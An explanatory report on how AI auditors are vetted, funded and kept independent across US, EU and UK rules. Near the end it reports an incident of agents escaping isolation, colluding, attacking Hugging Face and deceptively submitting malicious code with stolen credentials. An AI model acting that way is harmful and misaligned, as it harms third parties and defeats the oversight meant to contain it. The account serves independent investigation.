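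On December 3 the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The published commitments name no auditors and set no deadline for them to finish.

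The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for setting the standards for the controls, which is odd because an auditor needs to know the criteria before starting. An auditor who arrives early could point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but anyone who helps write them will later be judging their own advice. AIUC has the same problem when it helps the companies it tests.

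Desai identifies a bigger gap. The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by giving a team of specialists six months and access to its internal records, or by paying a consultant to read its policies for a week. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and reports that state what the auditor left out. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells this kind of assurance and would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. The criticism is still fair, and Illinois's law answers only part of it.

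A company that ignores the accord will face bad publicity and may annoy the president. Lying about compliance could be riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission could in principle punish a developer that invented an audit, as it punished TRUSTe for claiming checks that it had not carried out. But Duball observes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The Illinois Act may offer a better way to punish such lies, since it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

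The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, their auditors will start work a year before Illinois starts requiring audits. Their reports could help settle what such an audit should contain, but only if the companies publish them, which they haven't promised to do.

The table compares the four measures that set terms for auditors or for the companies that hire them.

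| Measure | Compulsory or voluntary | Who may audit | Who picks the auditor | What the public can read | Who can remove the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit compulsory for large frontier developers from 2028 | Any competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | The developer; the state has no procedure for it |
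| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Any auditor; the state designates some as IVOs | The company | The state's criteria for IVOs, but not necessarily any audit | The state can suspend or end an IVO's designation |
| California AB 1405 | Audits voluntary; registration compulsory for auditors from 2029 | Registered auditors only, for covered audits | The company | Details of registered auditors; the audit report goes to the company | The state can strike an auditor off the register |
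| White House accord | Voluntary | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no definition | The company | Not specified | The company |

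## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom vet AI certifiers?

The European Union's AI Act is much stricter about who may audit AI than Illinois or the White House accord, which leave companies largely free to decide who is qualified to audit them. A firm that wants to certify high-risk AI must first satisfy a national authority, which then designates it as a notified body. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can have the designation withdrawn. But the makers of most high-risk AI systems will never need a notified body, because the Act lets them assess their own products. The UK has started with the people who check AI systems, and hopes to turn AI assurance into a profession.

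### Which systems need an outside assessment?

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. AI that is a safety component of a product covered by these laws, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if the relevant law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

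The provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, must meet requirements on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. It shows that it has met them through a procedure called a conformity assessment, then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows who carries out the assessment:

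| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duty starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometrics: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by physical traits or inferring their emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied the EU's official standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit and other essential services, policing, migration, courts and elections | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
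| AI in medical devices, lifts and certain other products | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

Only one of the eight groups of uses in Annex III can therefore involve a notified body. Many people wrongly believe that all high-risk AI gets an outside audit, and certifiers' marketing sometimes reinforces this. The German testing company TÜV SÜD says in a press release carried by PresseBox that a notified body must verify the conformity of AI products in higher risk classes. That is true of many medical devices, but not of software that decides who gets a job or a loan.

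The Act's drafters limited outside assessment, at least at first, because they thought existing certifiers knew product safety well but had little experience of risks such as discrimination. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven groups without a new law, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

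### A face-recognition system and a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells football clubs a camera system that picks out banned fans in a crowd. This is remote biometric identification. If official standards cover all the Act's requirements and the company has followed them completely, it may assess the system itself. If the standards don't exist yet, or the company has followed only some of them, it must go to a notified body. (If the police or immigration authorities are going to use the system, a public regulator does the notified body's job.)

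The notified body examines the company's quality management and technical documents. It can inspect the training and test data where necessary, demand more tests, and run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can access the trained model, including its parameters. These powers are strong compared with those in Illinois, where the law doesn't specify whether an auditor may test the models. If the system passes, the certificate lasts up to four years, and the notified body periodically audits the company to check that it is keeping up its quality management.

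Suppose another company sells software that ranks job applicants' CVs. Its own staff check the documents, the quality management and the plan for monitoring the software after release. They sign the declaration, which the company has to keep for ten years, add the CE mark and register the software in an EU database. Employers can then use it to reject applicants before any outsider has examined it. The company risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but only if a regulator discovers that it has broken the rules. The EU's Act doesn't require an independent auditor or published selection rates for this software, while New York City's hiring law requires both, despite its many weaknesses.

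Both systems carry the CE mark. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears beside the mark, so a club or an employer can tell the two systems apart.

The rules for the medical chatbot from earlier sections depend on what its maker intends it to do. If the maker intends it to guide diagnosis or treatment, medical device law will normally require a notified body to assess it, and the chatbot will be high-risk. If the maker offers it only as general health information, it may fall outside both laws, although some patients will probably use it in much the same way.

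### What the product route can miss

Relying on product laws avoids assessing the same device twice, but most of those laws predate modern AI. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped every procedure that the product laws allow. They work for Germany's national accreditation body but wrote in their own names.

Their main objection is that the Act adopts each product law's criteria for what is dangerous. If a product didn't need a third-party assessment before, adding AI doesn't make it high-risk, even when the AI creates a new danger. One of their examples is custom-made medical software that informs decisions that could cause a patient's death. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, so this software isn't high-risk under the AI Act.

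Jacobs and colleagues also found that many product procedures do not require an audit of the manufacturer's quality management. This matters for AI because a notified body that examines only one version of a product learns little about how the company will handle the many versions that follow.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, seems to fix much of this second problem. It amended the AI Act in July, after the article had gone through review. Assessments of high-risk AI in the listed products must now cover quality management and include later surveillance.

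The Omnibus does little about the first problem. It also confirms that a manufacturer may still do without a notified body if the product's own law allows this for companies that follow official standards and the manufacturer also follows the AI standards in full. Machinery is no longer covered by this route at all. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

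### How a firm becomes a notified body

*Article 31*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else in the business with an economic interest in the system. Neither the firm nor its assessors may help design, develop or market high-risk AI, or do anything else that conflicts with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy. AIUC, which helps companies fix their agents before it tests them, would probably have to give up one of those roles to qualify.

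The firm must always have enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI. It may subcontract tests, but it needs people who can judge the subcontractor's work. It must carry suitable liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability. The Act sets no minimum cover, and a notified body's mistakes can be expensive, as the European scandal over faulty breast implants showed.

The firm goes through four steps:

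1. It applies to the notifying authority in its own country and states which kinds of AI it can assess. Under Article 29 it includes an accreditation certificate if it has one.
2. The authority checks the firm, or has the national accreditation body do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 28*, the officials who make the decision must not be the ones who did the checking, and the authority may not sell consultancy or compete with the firms it supervises.
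3. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it isn't.
4. If nobody objects, the firm can start work. If somebody does, the Commission consults those involved and decides.

Accreditation is therefore optional, though it speeds up the process. Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for firms that certify products, for the assessments set out in the AI Act itself, because these involve examining technical documents as well as auditing management. A certifier accredited only for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, has not shown that it can examine technical documents.

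The Omnibus also added a list of codes that limit what each notified body may assess. One set covers products and biometric uses. Another covers the technology, with separate codes for systems that process images, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as agents. To assess the medical chatbot, a firm would need to be competent in both medical devices and generative AI. The rule is sensible because a firm that has spent thirty years testing heart monitors may know very little about language models.

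The provider normally chooses and pays its notified body. The Omnibus creates an exception for some systems supervised by the Commission's AI Office. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays, but the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job immediately for poor work. The exception will cover few systems, because it excludes AI in the products listed in Annex I. It could apply, for example, to a face-recognition system that a frontier developer built on its own model.

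### How many notified bodies are there for AI?

There are probably very few notified bodies under the EU AI Act so far, and possibly none. Article 35 requires the Commission to keep a public list of these bodies and what they may assess, so a buyer can check whether a particular firm is on it.

In March, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first firm accredited for biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch national accreditor had approved it for all three kinds of biometric system. Accreditation is separate from designation, though a firm can give it to a notifying authority as evidence. DEKRA's announcement does not mention designation.

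Designation may take longer for medical devices. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation for AI can't begin until the EU and its member states have adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. A firm that applied in March 2027 and was designated a year later would have about five months to assess all its clients' AI before the duty starts in August 2028. Team-NB's members would gain from a simpler process, so they have a reason to stress the difficulties. But the EU also gave the slow creation of national assessment systems as one reason for the Omnibus.

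Under the Omnibus, firms that are already notified bodies under the listed product laws may assess high-risk AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided a national authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for the new designation by January 28, 2028. However, according to the Omnibus's introduction, this power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end six months before the duty for medical devices starts. The binding text includes only the application deadline, so a firm still waiting for a decision in the spring of 2028 might not know whether it could carry out these assessments.

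### How the EU can remove a notified body

The national authority monitors the notified bodies it has designated and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. The Commission must investigate whenever there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. If it finds a failure, it asks the member state to act, and if the state doesn't, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. This backup helps because a government may be reluctant to close a large domestic employer. But the Commission must first go through a committee of member states, so it is unlikely to act quickly.

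Removing a notified body creates a problem for its clients, whose products may be perfectly good. Their certificates can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them and reassesses them within a year. The authority can extend this, three months at a time, by up to 12 months more. That protects hospitals from suddenly losing a useful device. It also means that some systems could stay on sale for 21 months on the word of a firm that has lost its designation. (Certificates that the firm should never have issued don't get this grace period.)

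A notified body must also restrict, suspend or withdraw a client's certificate if the certified system stops meeting the requirements and the client doesn't fix it in time. It must report refusals and withdrawals to the authority and to other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a company that fails with one body to get a certificate from another.

Certificates for AI in listed products can last up to five years, long enough for a chatbot updated every week to go through 260 versions on one certificate. Only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

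### The new dates and the missing standards

Most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In the Omnibus, the European Union postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in products by a year, to August 2028. Advice written before July may therefore be out of date. For example, DEKRA urged manufacturers in its announcement to get certified before August 2026.

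The Omnibus also lets companies keep selling older systems. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely without assessing it under the Act. It must assess the software only if it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The rule spares companies from redoing old work, but it also encourages them to rush products out before the deadline and to call later changes minor.

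Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without saying how many wrong answers a medical chatbot may give. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards that fill in such details by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. In July 2026 the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed.

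Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption unless the EU publishes a reference to it, so a company can't rely on its existing certificate. If the standards aren't delivered, the Commission can write "common specifications" to replace them.

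Without standards, the invented company that makes the face-recognition system can't assess itself and must find one of the very few notified bodies. The one that makes the hiring software can still assess itself, but it has to decide what "appropriate" means. A notified body working without standards would have some of the same difficulty, as auditors have had with the vague duties in the Digital Services Act.

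### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, doesn't need a notified body or a CE mark for the model itself. The Act sets separate duties for these models, and developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that summer, while Meta refused.

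The Code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act says pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers that sign the chapter agree that, in addition to running their own tests, they will have independent outsiders evaluate each such model for risks such as help with biological weapons. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer chooses them, and no authority has to approve them.

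A developer may skip external evaluators in two situations. One is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through the full process. This exemption seems reasonable for a smaller version of an existing model, though the developer makes the comparison itself.

The other exception applies when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The search has to start early, and the Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a proper one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluators. This exception addresses NetChoice's complaint that Illinois requires auditors who don't exist. But a developer could offer terms that few good evaluators would accept, such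 as three weeks of work with limited access, and then report that it had found nobody suitable.

Under the Code, developers should also give independent evaluators free access to their models after release. These evaluators could find problems that the developer's chosen testers missed.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Omnibus notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and don't bring the presumption of compliance that official standards do. The duties in the Act are binding whether or not a developer signs. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

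Four months is too short a time to tell how the Commission will treat a developer that claims it couldn't find an evaluator. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years to fine X after opening its formal case. The Commission's power to appoint its own experts may matter sooner, because it lets the AI Office get a second opinion from someone the developer didn't choose.

### Why the UK began with a profession

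In its September 2025 roadmap, the British government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

| Option | What the buyer would learn | Why the government did not start there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certify or register people | The auditor has the right skills and follows a professional code | It did start here |
| Certify processes | The firm's method for, say, testing a system for bias meets a standard | Slow and costly; best practice is still changing |
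| Accredit firms | The firm is competent and impartial | Too few standards to accredit firms against |

The UK government worried that certifying a process would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist yet. It cited cybersecurity, where certification under a well-known international scheme takes six months to a year on average and many firms find it too expensive. AI auditors also combine methods differently for each client, so a client might learn little about the whole job from a certificate for one method.

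Accreditation had a similar problem, because accreditors need a standard to judge a firm against and there were few for AI. The EU has had a related difficulty, since it created a detailed system for approving certifiers before it had the standards they were supposed to use.

It is easier to start with auditors' skills, which are in short supply. Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train AI auditors in house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. It also found that auditors need to understand a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. The government estimated that the British AI assurance industry had 524 companies and about 12,500 workers in 2024, so there are many people to train.

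Cihon and colleagues rated certificates for people low, and their reasons apply to auditors too. A profession can partly address these concerns by requiring continued training and expelling members for bad work, as medicine and law do. But the roadmap describes setting up a regulated body straight away as premature, and the code of ethics will be voluntary. For now, British AI auditors will have no professional licence that could be revoked if they break the code.

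The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of testing highly capable systems, with a first round planned for spring 2026. The fund equals about 1% of the industry's estimated yearly output of £1 billion. It could help a few small firms develop tools that no client would pay for yet, but it won't change the industry much by itself.

The technology trade association techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported in June that the promised consortium had been launched, with BCS, the professional body for computing, as its chair. In its first year the consortium is to write the code of ethics, describe the skills each job requires and work out what information auditors need from their clients. A certification scheme would follow, probably starting with auditors, so the first certified auditors are unlikely to appear before the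 second half of 2027.

The list of information needs could be the most useful of the three tasks. According to the roadmap, clients often withhold information an auditor needs, sometimes because they fear revealing secrets and sometimes because nobody has told them what to provide. An agreed list would make a refusal easier to spot. It would not oblige companies to provide the information, whereas a notified body in the EU can deny a certificate to a provider that withholds it.

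techUK leads the group that represents industry in the consortium, including companies that build and buy AI. Those companies know what an audit involves in practice, but they will also be helping to decide how much auditors may ask of them.

A British qualification alone doesn't allow a firm to certify AI systems for the EU market. A notified body has to be established in an EU member state, unless the EU has an agreement with the firm's home country that lets it do the work. Without such an agreement, a British firm would need an EU subsidiary, which would have to go through the same four steps as any other applicant.

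## Who pays the auditor, and does it change the verdict?

Even where the law requires careful vetting of auditors, as in the EU, the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. An auditor who wants to keep a client may go easy on it. An experiment with polluting factories in India found that this was widespread, and that the same auditors became far more honest when someone other than the factory chose and paid them. It would be harder to set up the same arrangement for AI.

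### What an auditor gains by softening a finding

Suppose an auditor discovers that the medical chatbot gives wrong doses for children more often than its maker claims. The auditor can report this plainly or play it down. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the added chance of losing the client by being honest
- *V*, the value of the client's future fees
- *q*, the chance that somebody exposes a softened finding
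- *L*, what the auditor would then lose in damages, other clients and perhaps its licence

An auditor who cares only about money gains from softening the finding if:

*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*

In this toy model, with invented numbers, let *p* be 0.5, *V* $5 million, *q* 0.02 and *L* $50 million. Softening the verdict protects $2.5 million in expected fees and risks an expected loss of $1 million, so the auditor gains by softening it. If the chance of exposure rises from 2% to 10%, the expected loss is $5 million and the auditor does better by reporting honestly. The break-even chance of exposure is 5%.

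| Change to the example | Expected fees protected by softening | Expected loss from exposure | Does softening pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2.5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Chance of exposure rises to 10% | $2.5 million | $5 million | No |
| Loss if exposed doubles to $100 million | $2.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Client can't replace the auditor (*p* = 0) | $0 | $1 million | No |

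Heavy penalties are also less of a threat to small firms, and many AI evaluators are small. A laboratory worth $5 million can't lose $50 million, so *L* is at most $5 million, and softening a verdict is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 50%.

The model leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest even when they would profit from softening a verdict. It also treats the auditor as one person. In a firm, the partner who keeps the client may collect the bonus, while the firm bears most of the loss if the truth comes out years later.

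### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and send a report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

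Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's cooperation. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. They left 240 under the usual system and randomly selected the other 233 for a reformed one, which ran for two years:

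1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

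Near the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of factories audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the re-measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors most often reported readings just under the limit, which made a factory look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

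| | Usual system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-measurements | 19% | 14% |

The reform therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports, though some auditors evidently kept making up numbers. Some firms audited factories under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that didn't pay them, so the reform didn't work by attracting better auditors.

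About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories. These factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

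The pollution result is less certain than the one on false reports. Part of the effect comes from a few very dirty factories under the usual system, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it nearly in half. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per factory, but call these figures far from definitive.

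### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some would be unlikely to work alone. In the toy model, random assignment and central payment bring *p* close to zero, because the factory can't dismiss the auditor or withhold the fee. The factory could still offer a bribe, but re-inspection makes taking one riskier. Re-inspection without random assignment would still leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Higher pay without either would mostly just raise the auditor's income.

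Two comparisons give some evidence about the individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Near the end of the study, auditors who had recently been through a re-inspection reported more accurately at factories under the usual system, apparently because they realised they could be re-inspected there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

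The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if, for example, the people doing the re-inspections began colluding with the auditors.

### Which parts could work for AI?

Central payment looks the easiest to copy. A company could pay into a fund, and the fund could pay the auditor regardless of the findings. The fee would be hard to set, because AI companies differ more than textile plants do. A flat fee suited to a firm with one chatbot would be far too low for a frontier developer, and an underpaid auditor would do less thorough work. The fund could instead base the fee on the hours it expects the audit to take, estimated before it chooses an auditor.

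Random assignment suits markets with many similar companies and many competent auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms served the factories. Medical chatbots might eventually have a market like that, but there are only about half a dozen leading frontier developers and very few firms able to audit them. If four firms were qualified and three had conflicts of interest, only one could be assigned. An auditor also needs months to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work. These save money but give the auditor and client time to become friends.

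Re-inspection could be more exact for AI than for factories, because a factory's waste water changes from hour to hour, while a developer can keep a frozen copy of the chatbot that the auditor tested. A second laboratory could rerun a fifth of the tests on that copy. Some disagreement could be due to chance. If the auditor found 20 dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations and the second laboratory found 28 in a fresh 1,000, the difference of 8 would be only slightly larger than the standard error, about √(20 + 28), or 7. If the second laboratory found 50, chance would be an unlikely explanation. An interview with a worried engineer or a judgement about a company's safety culture is harder to repeat.

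Paying auditors for accuracy is the riskiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy, because it requires a trustworthy answer to compare with the auditor's. There, the auditors and the people who rechecked their work measured the same pollutants with the same standard equipment. An AI auditor who found a new way around a safeguard might look inaccurate if a second laboratory couldn't reproduce it. Auditors would then have a reason to stick to the usual tests. A bonus for confirmed discoveries might be better, although it would reward exaggeration if the findings were checked carelessly.

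The effect of honest audits also depends on somebody acting when they find problems. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off power or water at least once to about 10% of these factories. Most AI laws don't require officials to respond when an audit finds problems, so more honest auditors might leave the public better informed without changing how companies behave.

### Credit ratings

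Finance offers a test of the same incentive in a rich country with famous firms. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors paid for the grades until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they grade.

The two biggest rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared their grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher. When S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's grades rose mainly for bonds where it expected larger fees or the borrower was weaker.

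Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite also suggest that business interests can affect credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt that were central to the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades.

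In a 2003 study for the US Federal Reserve, however, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison found no sign that issuer-paid agencies delayed downgrades to please important clients. They concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

These findings are compatible. Covitz and Harrison studied ordinary corporate bonds, which many investors follow and whose failures soon become public. Collateralised debt obligations were complicated, a few large banks supplied most of the business, and rating errors took years to surface. Frontier AI is more like these obligations than ordinary bonds, so reputation may do little to keep its auditors honest.

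Competition can make credit ratings less reliable, because a client can take its business to another agency. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and predicted defaults less well. Having investors pay doesn't fully solve the problem either. In 2013 Egan-Jones, an American agency paid by investors, accepted an 18-month ban from officially rating certain securities after regulators accused it of misstating its experience.

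### How AI evaluators are funded now

Commercial auditors of AI, including those that review evidence for the AIUC-1 certificate, mostly charge the company they examine. The best-known evaluators of frontier models rely much more on donations. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists every donor of $70,000 or more, including a grant of about $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. Epoch AI learned the value of disclosure from FrontierMath, its mathematics test. Around the start of 2025, it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known.

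METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has stricter rules. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and employees of the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so a leading evaluator can apparently operate without fees from AI companies.

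METR used to be less strict. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

The companies still give METR access to their models and large amounts of free use, which it needs for evaluations and research.

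### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research investigate.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigators' access. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in what they had seen.

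The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut away, or search the company's systems themselves. The agreed scope was seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned repairs were adequate, though a customer might care about these most.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level. An evaluator without tens of millions in donations could hardly have bought these credits, so a developer can decide who is able to investigate it by choosing who gets them for free.

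Most of the credits went on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR used to analyse the transcripts because there was far too much text for three people to read. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR states that it wasn't protected against the model lying in its analysis. METR noticed no lies, but it found that the model too readily adopted the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

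Using another developer's model to review OpenAI's would have reduced the conflict of interest, but OpenAI might well have refused to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises could have been a compromise. Even if it was weaker, investigators could have used it to recheck a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The two sides worked out wording to describe the redactions, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR also revised the structure, emphasis and tone in response to other suggestions from OpenAI.

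METR writes in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. In the toy model, METR has no fees to lose, but *V* is still positive because METR wants to be invited back.

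METR handled the conflict mainly by disclosing it. Readers can therefore discount the report, but they can't tell by how much, because they can't see how METR would have worded it without the conflict.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the online forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted the sort of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. The board is a public agency with legal powers, so it doesn't need an airline's invitation.

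### Conflicts that have nothing to do with fees

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke the access, and that METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

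The comparison is fair, although accountants have a far larger pool to recruit from. It is harder to tell whether such ties soften reports. METR published the facts Gyges relies on, which suggests it is somewhat willing to embarrass itself, but this doesn't show whether it left out other findings.

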